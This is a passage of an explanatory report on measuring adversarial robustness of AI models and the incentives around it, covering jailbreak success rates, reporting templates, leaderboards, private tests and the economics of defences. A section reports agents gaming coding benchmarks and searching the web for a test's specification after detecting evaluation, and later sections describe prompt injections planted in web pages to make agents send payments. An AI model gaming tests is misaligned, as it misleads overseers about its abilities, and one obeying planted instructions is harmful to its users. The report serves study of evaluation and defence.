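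Counting attempts is simpler. If every attempt had a 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would need about 21 on average. But if some scenarios are never broken, the average is infinite, and the median is more useful. For Opus 4.5, the median is between 10 and 100 attempts, since attackers broke 33.6% of scenarios within ten and 63.0% within a hundred. However, attempts can take very different amounts of work. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* notes that two attacks with the same number of responses may differ greatly in computation, for example because one uses other models to write its prompts.

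Another approach is to compare a model's behaviour with and without an attack. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs shared benchmarks, has done this with AILuminate, its safety benchmark, by comparing scores on plain hazardous requests with scores on jailbreak prompts. The drop in score shows how much the attack adds to the harm the model would do anyway. According to Conley and Chang, the underlying benchmark has over 43,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories, all of them single-turn, so it can't measure resistance to attacks that take place over a longer conversation.

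Readers need the scores with and without jailbreaks as well as the drop between them, because the drop alone can mislead. Suppose model A answers safely 98% of the time without jailbreaks and 78% with them, while model B does so 70% and 65% of the time. A's score drops 20 points and B's only 5, but A is safer in both conditions.

### Tests that age and tests that models can cheat

Even a well-designed score becomes less informative over time. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers kept using network intrusion datasets for more than a decade, although the datasets had become obsolete within two years. Benchmarks for AI agents face the same risk, because developers can train on published tests and attackers find methods the tests don't include.

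Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest updating a benchmark's tasks over time, much as a consumer price index updates its basket of goods when people buy different things. A changing test makes it harder to compare this year's model with last year's, so they suggest keeping one stable set of tasks and adding a second set that testers regularly refresh. If a model does much better on the stable set than on the new one, its developer may have improved the score without improving security.

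Agents can also cheat on tests. Abdelnabi and colleagues focus mainly on agents that do security work, such as finding flaws in software. For an agent that is good at this, breaking into the test and reading the answers may be easier than solving the task. They cite an audit in which agents exploited weaknesses in the coding benchmarks SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench 100% of the time. In another test, agents that had worked for a long time detected that they were being tested and searched the web for the benchmark's specification.

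One remedy is to hide random values where an honest agent has no reason to look, and to discard the score if a value turns up in the agent's work. Testers can also pay for a deliberate attempt to cheat, then report its budget. If an agent can't break the benchmark for $10,000, and the tasks cost less than that to solve, an honest solution is probably the easier route to a high score. The paper offers this as a rough guide, since a better attacker might need less.

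Abdelnabi and colleagues add that no existing benchmark tests whether an agent is both effective at security tasks and safe to deploy. AgentDojo measures effectiveness and safety on everyday tasks, but for security work a buyer has to combine scores from separate tests, which may have been run on different versions of the agent.

### A reporting template

A developer can easily improve a system's robustness figures by making it less useful, so a report should also give figures for usefulness and over-refusal. All of these figures should come from the same version, with the same settings and safeguards. Otherwise, a developer could test robustness with a strict filter and usefulness without it. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5, for example, reports no significant increase in excessive refusals, but that assessment leaves out the separate safeguards that gave the browser extension its lowest ASR.

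| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| System | Version, date, reasoning setting, and results with and without safeguards |
| Attacker | Knowledge, tools, budget, and whether the attacker adapted to this defence |
| Success | Definition, degrees of harm, and the judge's measured error rate |
| Attempts | ASR at 1, 10 and 100, with the denominator and number of scenarios |
| Conversation | Single-turn and multi-turn ASR on the same requests |
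| Worst case | ASR for each class of attack, and the range across repeated runs |
| Effort | Median attempts, expert hours or money needed for a success |
| Age | Date of the attacks, and results on a fresh set |
| Usefulness | Share of ordinary tasks completed, with and without the defence |
| Over-refusal | Share of harmless requests refused, with the sample size |

The evidence is strongest for reporting the type of attacker and the number of attempts. Several teams have shown that adaptive attacks defeat defences that score well against static ones, and tests by Anthropic and by Feng and colleagues show large differences between one attempt and many. Sharma and colleagues' prototype had a high refusal rate, which justifies reporting over-refusal. Usefulness is also worth reporting because agents could not complete some tasks with CaMeL.

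Cisco's study supports reporting settings and conversations, but it is a single study by a company with a stake in the results, and it doesn't isolate the effect of extra turns. The evidence on degrees of harm comes from only 42 attacks. Expert hours and fresh test sets are sensible proposals, but there is less evidence that they predict how well a product will withstand real attackers. A developer with little money for testing should start with an adaptive attack on the finished product, report ASR at several values of *k*, and run the same product on harmless requests.

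## What do research papers, leaderboards and model launches reward?

Measuring robustness properly takes skilled attackers, many attempts and a lot of computing, so people will do it regularly only if they are rewarded for it. A score usually appears first in a research paper, and may then appear on a leaderboard, in a developer's announcement of a new model and finally in a customer's comparison of products. Robustness results can be left out at each of these stages.

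*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop that policy centres at Georgetown University and Stanford held in July 2022 for experts from companies, universities and government. It says that incentives in all three sectors encourage, to some extent, a fixation on small gains in summary performance metrics, and that adversarial machine learning made up less than 1% of academic AI research "by some counts".

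The statement about incentives is an expert judgement, and the report offers no measurement to support it. The percentage comes from a count, published in February 2022, of research on AI safety. Musser and colleagues point out that safety is a broader subject than security. The share of adversarial research was therefore probably lower still, although the count may have missed some security topics.

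### How many papers deal with attacks

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of how rarely AI safety research deals with racism, includes a newer count. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. Of these, 422 fell under red teaming, 127 under adversarial robustness and 124 under safeguards, together just under 1% of the total.

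*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers only generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 and counts all work on safety and reliability.

| Count | Papers covered | Papers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva, attacks and safeguards | 69,290 | 673 | 1.0% |
| Silva, all AI safety | 69,290 | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| *Real-World Gaps*, universities | 3,140 | 438 | 13.9% |
| *Real-World Gaps*, companies | 1,272 | 255 | 20.0% |

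Silva's 1% leaves out work on the robustness of image classifiers, which the study counts under reliability, and none of the ten conferences is on computer security. The figure is also an average over a period of fast growth. In 2025, about 60% of the 1,282 safety papers, or roughly 770 of the year's 20,160 papers, fell into groups that cover attacks and safeguards but also alignment training and risk evaluations. The share for attacks and safeguards alone must therefore have been below 3.8%.

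A small share of papers doesn't prove neglect, because nobody has established the right share. The number of papers may matter less than what they earn credit for.

### What earns a paper credit

Birhane and colleagues studied what influential papers present as their merits. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), Abeba Birhane's thesis, explains the method. The team took 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, from the years 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They then labelled the values expressed in more than 3,500 sentences. Two people labelled 40% of the papers, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.61, where

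κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two readers would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.61 means that they agreed about 80% of the time.

According to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), performance was the most common value in the 2021 version of the study, appearing in 87% of the papers. Building on earlier work came second. *Metaethical Perspectives* argues that emphasis on performance measures reinforces itself by steering later researchers towards the same goal.

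A claim of better performance can be about robustness, as when a team raises robust accuracy on RobustBench. The study shows that influential papers advertise improved scores, but its "performance" label is too broad to show how often those scores were measured under attack. The most recent papers it examined also date from 2019, before chatbots became common.

In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) sorted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. Security venues had 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers, while AI venues were nearly even, with 332 and 297. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each had slightly more defence papers than attack papers.

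Zhang explains the imbalance by comparing what attack and defence papers have to show. An attack needs to work only once, perhaps on one version of one model under favourable conditions. Reviewers expect a defence to work on many models, withstand attackers who adapt, and leave accuracy and speed intact. Attack researchers can also claim novelty more easily, because each new product gives them something new to break. If someone later breaks a defence, its creators lose much of their credit, whereas an attack can still count as a discovery after developers have fixed the weakness.

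The counts are less convincing than the explanation. Several of the most lopsided reviews were about a particular kind of attack, so they naturally cited attack papers. Zhang gives an average ratio of 2.15 attack papers per defence paper for a second group of surveys, but averaging ratios gives lopsided surveys extra weight. Dividing the total number of attack papers in those surveys by the total number of defence papers gives about 1.6. Companies may also keep their defences secret, which would make the published record look more one-sided than the work actually is.

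The history of failed defences suggests that reviewers have often been less strict than Zhang implies. Leading conferences accepted SABRE and the seven defences that relied on obfuscated gradients, all on the basis of weak tests. Conferences therefore seem to reward successful attacks and impressive defence scores, even though a defence can score well without being robust.

Defences that work in research papers may not reach products. Musser and colleagues note that standard machine learning libraries help engineers build hundreds of kinds of model but offer little support for common defences. Many default settings favour speed and small gains in performance over security. One workshop participant estimated that adding a model to a product takes two lines of code, while adding defences can take hundreds.

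### What leaderboards rank

RobustBench ranks image models by robust accuracy, so researchers who raise that score get public credit. A comparable ranking for chatbots has been harder to maintain. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* leaderboard tested models on 1,000 prompts written by ten full-time red teamers and ranked them by how few seriously harmful answers they gave. The company, which sells data and testing to AI developers, marks the leaderboard as deprecated as of January 2025.

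The leaderboard's retirement is not good evidence that Scale AI lost interest in robustness. The company's website lists it under "Legacy" along with leaderboards for coding, mathematics and instruction following, and still has a safety category. The test also had limits that would have mattered more with time. Its prompts were fixed, and each attacker could send only one message. The red teamers wrote 91.5% of the prompts without a target model in mind, which made the ranking fairer but meant most attacks were not adaptive.

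Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, reports results from MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark and version 0.5 of its jailbreak test. Several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" for safety under ordinary use, but every model tested did worse on jailbreak prompts. A developer that can choose which result to advertise has an incentive to choose the ordinary-use rating.

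Ren and colleagues compared models and found that higher capability scores did not go with better resistance to jailbreaks. A customer who picks the top model in a general capability ranking therefore learns little about how it behaves under attack.

### What developers publish with a new model

According to Stanford HAI, almost all leading developers report results on capability benchmarks such as MMLU (an exam in many subjects) and SWE-bench (a programming test), but few report results on responsible AI, which includes safety, fairness, privacy and security. AI News describes the table of responsible-AI benchmarks in Stanford HAI's report as mostly empty. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of these benchmarks, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a result on StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark.

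A developer with an empty cell may still have run tests, because the table tracks only named benchmarks that several developers could use and leaves out attacks a company developed itself. But as long as most cells are empty, a missing robustness score does little to make one developer look worse than another, whereas a missing programming score would stand out.

A reasonable rule for comparing launches is to count a robustness figure only if it is an absolute result on a test with an attacker, and to note whether it covers a particular use, such as browsing or coding. A statement that a model is "more resistant" than the last one doesn't count, because the reader can't tell how often attacks still succeed. In early 2026, VentureBeat compared three developers' documents on prompt injection. Under this rule, its findings are as follows.

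| Model | Results for separate uses | Results for repeated attempts | Results with and without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Yes, from 0% to 78.6% | Yes, from 1 to 200 attempts | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | No, overall benchmark scores only | No | No |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | No, improvement over earlier models only | No | No |

By this rule, Anthropic reported figures for several uses, OpenAI reported figures without separating them by use, and Google reported none. Where a figure appears also matters, since more customers will read an announcement than a system card. Anthropic put a chart of attack success rates in its announcement of Opus 4.5, but put its results for browsing, coding and operating a computer in the system card. VentureBeat took the Opus 4.6 figures from a 212-page system card.

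This comparison comes from a news outlet that attributed Anthropic's figures for the previous model to the wrong test, so it needs checking against the documents. The article's table also mixes models in at least one place, listing more than 400 outside testers for GPT-5.2 when the text attributes them to the original GPT-5. The broad difference between the companies is more believable than any single entry in the table, because it fits what Stanford HAI found with a different method.

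The figures for Opus 4.6 also show why a developer might prefer to publish less, because a reader who compares its card with the one for Opus 4.5 could conclude that the newer model is much weaker against attacks. When Opus 4.6 operated a computer and reasoned at length, the attacker succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and in 57.1% with them. The corresponding figure for Opus 4.5 without safeguards was 0.0%. Much of the increase may come from a better test, since Anthropic had called its earlier test saturated and promised stronger attacks.

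The sample is probably also small, since the two percentages match attacks succeeding in 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios. A company that publishes results from a harder test risks headlines about a 78.6% failure rate, which it could avoid by publishing only relative improvements.

Customers can't assume that an unpublished number would have been reassuring. VentureBeat cites a test of GPT-5.2 by Promptfoo, an outside testing company, in which the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 4.3% at baseline to 78.5% in multi-turn conversations. In the introduction to Stanford HAI's AI Index, the co-chairs write that leading labs are disclosing less and that independent tests don't always confirm what developers report. The report also cites a transparency index on which companies' average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The largest gaps it names concern training data,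 compute and effects after release rather than robustness.

### Would private tests widen what developers work on?

If developers work on whatever appears in public tests, an evaluator could add robustness to the tests. But no evaluator knows every weakness that will matter. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), ask whether an evaluator can encourage work on skills outside its own tests by keeping the tests secret. They model evaluation as a game:

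1. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and score the model.
2. The developer, who knows these rules, decides how to train the model.
3. The evaluator chooses the tasks, and the developer's reward is the score.

Society cares about all tasks, including those that the evaluator doesn't know. If μ(f) is the importance of task *f*, and f(θ) is the score of model θ on it, the benefit to society is

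u(θ) = Σ over f of μ(f) × f(θ)

If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that if the evaluator knows only some of the tasks, no fixed set can guarantee the best outcome, because the best model for the published tasks may do poorly on the rest. If the evaluator picks one task at random from a private collection, the developer maximises its expected score over every task it thinks might come up, which can include tasks the evaluator doesn't have.

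A case with two skills shows the effect. Let *a* be the model's ordinary skill and *b* its robustness. The developer has a limited budget, a² + b² ≤ 1, which has the same form as the budget in the paper's simulation. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the score on each test equal the skill, and let society value the two equally. If the developer believes that the private test will be about robustness with probability *q*, it maximises

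(1 − q)a + qb

The best choice divides *a* and *b* in the ratio (1 − q) to q.

| Developer's belief *q* | Ordinary skill | Robustness | Benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, because the published test covers only ordinary skill | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| 20% | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

With a 20% chance of a robustness test, the developer gives up 3% of its ordinary skill and gains a good deal of robustness. This happens because the budget is curved, so the first gains in robustness require giving up little ordinary skill. If the budget were a straight line, a + b ≤ 1, the developer would put everything into ordinary skill whenever *q* was below 50%, and a secret test would change nothing.

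The developer's choice therefore depends on how much accuracy they have to give up. In the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues, lowering clean accuracy from 99% to 95% raises the limit on robust accuracy from 19% to 95%. A developer who could reach both limits would gain by switching to the more robust model once the chance of a robustness test exceeded 5%. If robustness lowered a product's ordinary performance by as much as it raised its performance under attack, the chance would have to exceed 50%.

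Truong and colleagues also limit how much society can lose under a private random test:

loss ≤ 4B × TV(μ, π)

Here *B* is the largest difference that the choice of model can make to any task's score, and π is the developer's belief about which tasks will come up. TV, the total variation distance, is zero if that belief matches the tasks' real importance and one if the two don't overlap at all. Since the loss can never exceed *B*, the formula narrows the possible loss only when the distance is below one quarter. In the two-skill case, this requires the developer to put the chance of a robustness test above 25%. The theorem's guarantee is strongest when developers already expect evaluators to test what matters.

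### Secrets leak

A leaderboard that runs repeatedly gives away its secrets. In the paper's model, the developer sees which tasks the evaluator used in each round and adjusts its beliefs. If the evaluator uses *k* tasks per round from *N* possible ones, and the developer starts with accurate beliefs, then after *t* rounds

loss ≤ 4B × kt / (kt + N)

With 400 possible tasks and ten per round, this limit passes *B* in the 14th round and no longer guarantees anything after that. Using fewer tasks per round slows the leak but makes scores noisier. A test with ten tasks has about twice the standard error of one with forty, so model rankings may change by chance.

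The proposed remedy is to keep adding tasks where the evaluator finds gaps, for instance after users report failures or an audit turns up an untested skill. Truong and colleagues simulated this using eight skills they derived from data in MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark. The simulated evaluator knew about four of them. Without new tasks, the loss grew over time, and faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks per round. With regular additions, the loss rose at first and then fell. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and updating slowly, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks operate by default.

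The developers in this simulation were computer programs that optimized only for a score, and none of the eight skills involved an attacker. Real developers also take time to change their training. If a test is kept private, outsiders can't easily check it for mistakes or favouritism.

A private robustness benchmark made of old attacks would stop a developer from training on those exact prompts, but it would still be static. An evaluator would also need people who adapt their attacks to each new model, and the developer would have to expect this testing before deciding how to train the model.

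## When does it pay a company to make its model robust?

A defence pays for itself when it saves the company more than it costs. The savings include only the company's own avoided losses, such as stolen money, refunds and departing customers. The costs include building and running the defence, and any extra mistakes or refusals it causes on ordinary inputs. A company that few people attack, or whose attackers mostly hurt someone else, may lose money by making its model robust.

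### A break-even formula

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue that most companies should not build robust models yet. They compare the expected loss per input from an ordinary model with that from a robust one:

ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

robust model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

Here *A* is the ordinary model's clean accuracy, *z* is the accuracy lost by making the model robust, and *p* is the share of inputs that come from attackers. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. The formulas assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model gets attacked inputs wrong no more often than ordinary ones.

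If both kinds of error cost the same, the two losses are equal when

z = Ap

In Raff and colleagues' example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks. The robust model is then worth having only if it gives up less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so it must be more than 94.05% accurate.

Attacks often cost more than ordinary errors, however. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan that a bank's model approves by mistake. An honest borrower may pay the money back, or a court may order it, but a fraudster may have moved it abroad. Writing *r* for cₐ/cₙ, the break-even point becomes

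z = rpA / (1 − p + rp)

The table gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting when the ordinary model is 95% accurate.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Attack costs the same as an error | Ten times as much | A hundred times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10 points | 0.94 points | 8.64 points |
| 1% | 0.95 points | 8.72 points | 47.74 points |

Raff and colleagues' advice therefore depends on attacks being rare and costing not much more than other errors. A bank that loses a hundred times as much to a fraudster as to an ordinary error could accept a large drop in accuracy for a more robust model, even if only one application in a thousand is an attack.

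Real robust models also fail under attack more often than the formula assumes. The current RobustBench leader, which gives up 1.1 points of clean accuracy, still fails on about a quarter of attacked images. If every error costs the company the same amount, this model's errors cost less in total than the ordinary model's once attacks exceed about 1.5% of inputs. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an error on a clean image, the threshold falls to about 0.15%.

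The company also has to pay for training. If robust training costs an extra *D*, the company handles *N* inputs, and each error of either kind costs *c*, the robust model pays when

N × c × (Ap − z) > D

Raff and colleagues, citing Mądry and colleagues, say that robust training can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training. But the method Mądry and colleagues describe takes only about eight times as much for a network of the same size, so this part of the argument looks overstated.

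### Protection outside the model

Whether it pays to make a model robust also depends on the other ways a company could stop the same attack. It can require users to register, add rules that limit what the model decides, or retrain the model often enough that old attacks stop working. It can also have people check a random sample of the model's decisions, which helps it estimate *p*. If 300 randomly chosen inputs contain no attacks, the company can be about 95% confident that attacks make up less than 1% of all inputs, provided its checkers can recognise attacks.

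Raff and colleagues review eight supposedly real-world cases in the version they published at a 2025 conference. In the costliest, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a Chinese government facial recognition system, and obtained $77 million through false invoices. Raff and colleagues argue that in-person registration and a cryptographic key would have been a better defence than face recognition. For an antivirus product, however, they say a robust model was one of the few workable options. Anyone could buy the product and study a copy at home, so the company couldn't keep attackers away from the model.

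They recommend that governments, banks and companies whose models go into other companies' products take robustness seriously now. They expect robustness to become worthwhile for everyone else later, because as a company fixes its ordinary security problems, attacking the model eventually becomes the easiest way in.

The weakest part of the argument is the evidence about *p*. Raff and colleagues use their own judgement to estimate the likelihood of each type of attack, and put it close to zero whenever the attacker would need full knowledge of the model. A company facing different attackers could get a different answer from the same formula.

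### What real attackers do

Some independent evidence suggests that sophisticated attacks are rare. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that security teams have given adversarial defences low priority because actual attackers use simple tactics. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples.

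Apruzzese and colleagues then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to spot fraudulent websites. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that phishers had used for decades.

This evidence would miss attacks that succeeded without being noticed. An attack that worked perfectly would have made the detector confident that a page was harmless, so the page would not have been among the 9,000. Incident databases would omit such attacks too. Apruzzese and colleagues concede the point in their slides, where they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

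Attackers can also work without gradients. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries and relied on its knowledge of phishing. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could try random changes instead of computing the best ones. Because gradient attacks are rare, a company has reason to spend less on defences against them, but their rarity is little evidence of how often simpler attacks succeed.

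For software that detects network intruders, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) describes most defences against gradient attacks as expensive with a low return, because intruders can use simple changes that require no knowledge of the model. Similarly, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI and found that researchers often assume attackers have more access than companies allow. But all six types of attack it studied were possible in practice, and some need so little access that companies still need protection.

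Carlini and colleagues recommend testing a defence on the assumption that the attacker knows how it works. Apruzzese and colleagues, however, see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common. Carlini's standard is right for a researcher who claims that a defence is robust, but a company with a limited budget may reasonably start with the common attackers, as long as it doesn't advertise the result as protection against attackers who know more.

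Research gives companies little help in working out whether robustness pays. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the attackers' labour.

### Agents that read and act

Several of these arguments are weaker for agents. An attacker can plant instructions in a web page or an email using ordinary language, without gradients or access to the model. *AgentCanary* (2026), a test of agents, points out that text planted once may affect many agents repeatedly. And because an agent can act, a successful attack can do far more damage than a wrong label would.

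Attacks on current agents also work fairly often in tests. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) gave agents a real computer with test accounts for email, chat and a digital wallet. Across five models, planted instructions succeeded in 10.7% to 29.6% of cases. But such tests tend to give attackers more information than they would usually have, and don't measure how often attacks occur, as Dziemian and colleagues say of their own competition.

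Records of actual incidents suggest that attackers have caused little of the harm so far. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents involving AI agents in 2025 and 2026:

| Type of incident | Number |
|---|---|
| Attacks that researchers demonstrated on a released product | 89 |
| Harm in real use | 72 |
| Developers' own tests | 28 |
| Attack campaigns described in threat reports | 10 |

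Of the 72 incidents that caused harm in real use, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injections. The most common harm was lost data, in 32 cases. Yet the weakness behind prompt injection was the root cause of 82 of the 199 incidents. Researchers can exploit this weakness in real products, but there are few recorded cases of criminals doing so.

The trend gives companies a reason to work on accidents first. Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while those with an attacker rose from 50 to 59. Some protections would help with both. For example, if an agent has to ask before deleting files, it is less likely to delete them by mistake or on an attacker's orders. But a catalogue like this doesn't show how much money the incidents cost, and it misses attacks that victims didn't notice or report.

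Attackers seem to be becoming more interested in planting instructions for AI agents in web pages. Google searched a large public archive of web pages for such instructions, and Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes its finding that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Most seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual website owners, and didn't use the advanced methods in recent research. In July 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with instructions meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for these attacks. These reports are much stronger evidence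 of attempted attacks than of losses.

An invented example shows why the difference matters to a company. Suppose its agents carry out a million tasks a year, one task in 10,000 involves a planted instruction, 20% of these attacks succeed, and each success costs the company $5,000. The expected loss is

1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.20 × $5,000 = $100,000 a year

Even with an ASR of 20%, a defence that costs $500,000 a year would not pay for itself. If attackers reached one task in 1,000 instead, the loss would be $1 million, and the defence would pay for itself if it stopped more than half of the attacks. The company needs to know both how often its agents encounter attacks and how often those attacks succeed, but tests like LivePI measure only the success rate.

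### When other people bear the loss

So far the calculation has included only the company's own losses. But an attack on an agent may empty a user's bank account, and a jailbroken chatbot may help someone harm a stranger. Economists call losses like these, which fall on people outside the decision, externalities.

In another invented example, a defence costs a developer $10 million and would prevent $30 million of harm, of which the developer would bear $6 million.

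| | Harm avoided | Cost of defence | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $6 million | $10 million | −$4 million |
| Society, including the developer | $30 million | $10 million | +$20 million |

The developer declines, although society would be $20 million better off with the defence. The developer's managers could have perfect information about the danger and still decide this way. In general, if *H* is the total harm and *s* is the share that the developer bears, there is a conflict whenever the cost *C* lies between the two:

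sH < C < H

In the example, the developer would reject any defence that costs between $6 million and $30 million. Liability law could change that decision by making the developer bear more than a third of the harm.

Raff and colleagues may be right that most companies would lose money on robust models, but unless cₐ includes everyone's losses, their formula doesn't show that low spending is best for society. The difference between the company's losses and everyone's losses is small for a bank that refunds its customers after a fraud, but it could be very large for the maker of a chatbot that helps with a serious crime.

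### Security that buyers cannot see

Users who expect to suffer the losses could in principle pay more for a robust product, but only if they know which products are robust. In his 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"*, the economist George Akerlof showed how a market can fail when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. His example was the used car market, where a "lemon" is a bad car.

Suppose half the agents on sale are robust and half are weak, and that buyers can't tell them apart. The prices are again invented.

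| | Worth to a buyer | Cost to the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Robust agent | $100 | $85 |
| Weak agent | $60 | $50 |

A buyer who is equally likely to get a robust or a weak agent will pay at most $80. At that price, sellers of robust agents lose $5 on each sale, so they leave the market or stop paying for robustness. Buyers then learn to expect weak agents and pay no more than $60. If buyers could tell which agents were robust, each sale of a robust agent would create $15 of value for buyer and seller together, compared with $10 for a weak one.

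Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, applied this argument to software in 2001. Buyers have little reason to believe a seller's claims about security, so they don't pay extra for it, and honest sellers can't recover what they spend on it. AI developers may not even know how robust their own products are. Many failed defences had scored well in tests by their own developers, who believed the results.

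### A race to release

A developer may also fear that competitors will take its customers while it works on robustness. In an invented game, two developers each choose whether to release an agent now or spend several months making it robust. The market is worth $16 million in profit, which they split equally if they release at the same time. If only one releases now, it gets $13 million and the other gets $3 million. A developer that releases now also loses $3 million to attacks.

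| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 3, B gets 10 |
| A releases now | A gets 10, B gets 3 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

If B waits, A earns $10 million by releasing now and $8 million by waiting. If B releases now, A earns $5 million by doing the same and $3 million by waiting. Releasing now is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both release weak products and earn $5 million each, when they could have earned $8 million each if both had waited.

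Being first is worth $5 million here, so the race ends if each developer's losses from attacks exceed that amount. With losses of $6 million, A would earn $7 million by releasing alone and $2 million by releasing alongside B, and would do better to wait in both cases. But if users bore half of those losses, the developers would face the same payoffs as in the original game. Externalities therefore make racing worse, and a rule that applied to both developers could leave both better off.

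Real companies play such a game more than once. They can copy each other's defences, win customers by being safer, or agree on a common standard. The game shows how competition could lead to weak products even when each developer would prefer robust ones, but whether AI developers face payoffs like these is an empirical question.

### How much of an expected loss to spend

Most security spending isn't a choice between one defence and none. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) asked how much a company should spend when each extra dollar buys a little more protection. Let *v* be the chance that an attack succeeds without extra spending, and *L* the loss from a success multiplied by the chance that someone attacks. The expected loss is then vL. If spending *m* dollars lowers the chance of success to S(m, v), the company should choose the *m* that maximises

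( v − S(m, v) ) × L − m

A company should stop spending on robustness when the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad classes of curve relating security spending to the probability of a breach, this point comes before spending reaches 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss.

A simpler curve, for which the same limit holds, shows where the number comes from. Suppose every extra dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, so that S = v × e^(−am). Let *k* = avL, which is how many dollars of expected loss the first dollar of spending prevents. The best spending, as a share of the expected loss, is

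ln(k) / k

A company should spend the largest share of its expected loss on robustness, 1/e or about 37%, when the first dollar prevents about $2.72 of loss (*k* = e). If the expected loss is $10 million and the first dollar prevents $5 of it, the company should spend $3.2 million, or 32%, and accept a remaining expected loss of $2 million. If the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of loss, the company should spend nothing.

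Gordon and Loeb also found that a company may do best to neglect its most vulnerable systems. One of their curves is S = v^(αm+1), where α measures how productive the spending is. Spending enough to raise the exponent to 10 cuts an attack's chance of success from 50% to 0.1%, but only from 99% to about 90%. If the available defences behave like this, a developer whose model fails under almost every attack might reasonably spend its money elsewhere.

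The 37% limit is a result about certain curves, and nobody derived it from data on AI. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, mathematicians later extended it to many other curves, but it has exceptions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, considered a defence that removes the risk entirely once spending reaches an amount *b*:

S = v × (1 − m/b)^q

For this curve, the best spending can be as high as ((q − 1)/q)^(q−1) of the expected loss. This is 50% when *q* is 2 and approaches 100% as *q* approaches 1. When *q* is near 1, each dollar buys almost as much protection as the one before, so the company has no reason to stop early. Willemson showed that spending close to 50% can be optimal under Gordon and Loeb's original assumptions, but spending near 100% is optimal only if a smoothness condition on the curve is dropped.

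Willemson also describes Kjell Hausken's work on curves where the first dollars spent achieve little and later ones achieve more. Defences for language models may well follow this pattern, since adaptive attackers have beaten many simple defences. A company that spends little might then get almost nothing for it, and would have to choose between a large investment and none.

*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who responds to the defender's spending and also weighs costs against gains. It finds that the best amount for the defender to spend can be as high as the whole potential loss, and can jump suddenly between that amount and nothing. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) finds that an expected change in technology could instead lower the best spending today, so a developer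 that plans to replace its model in six months may have a reason to wait.

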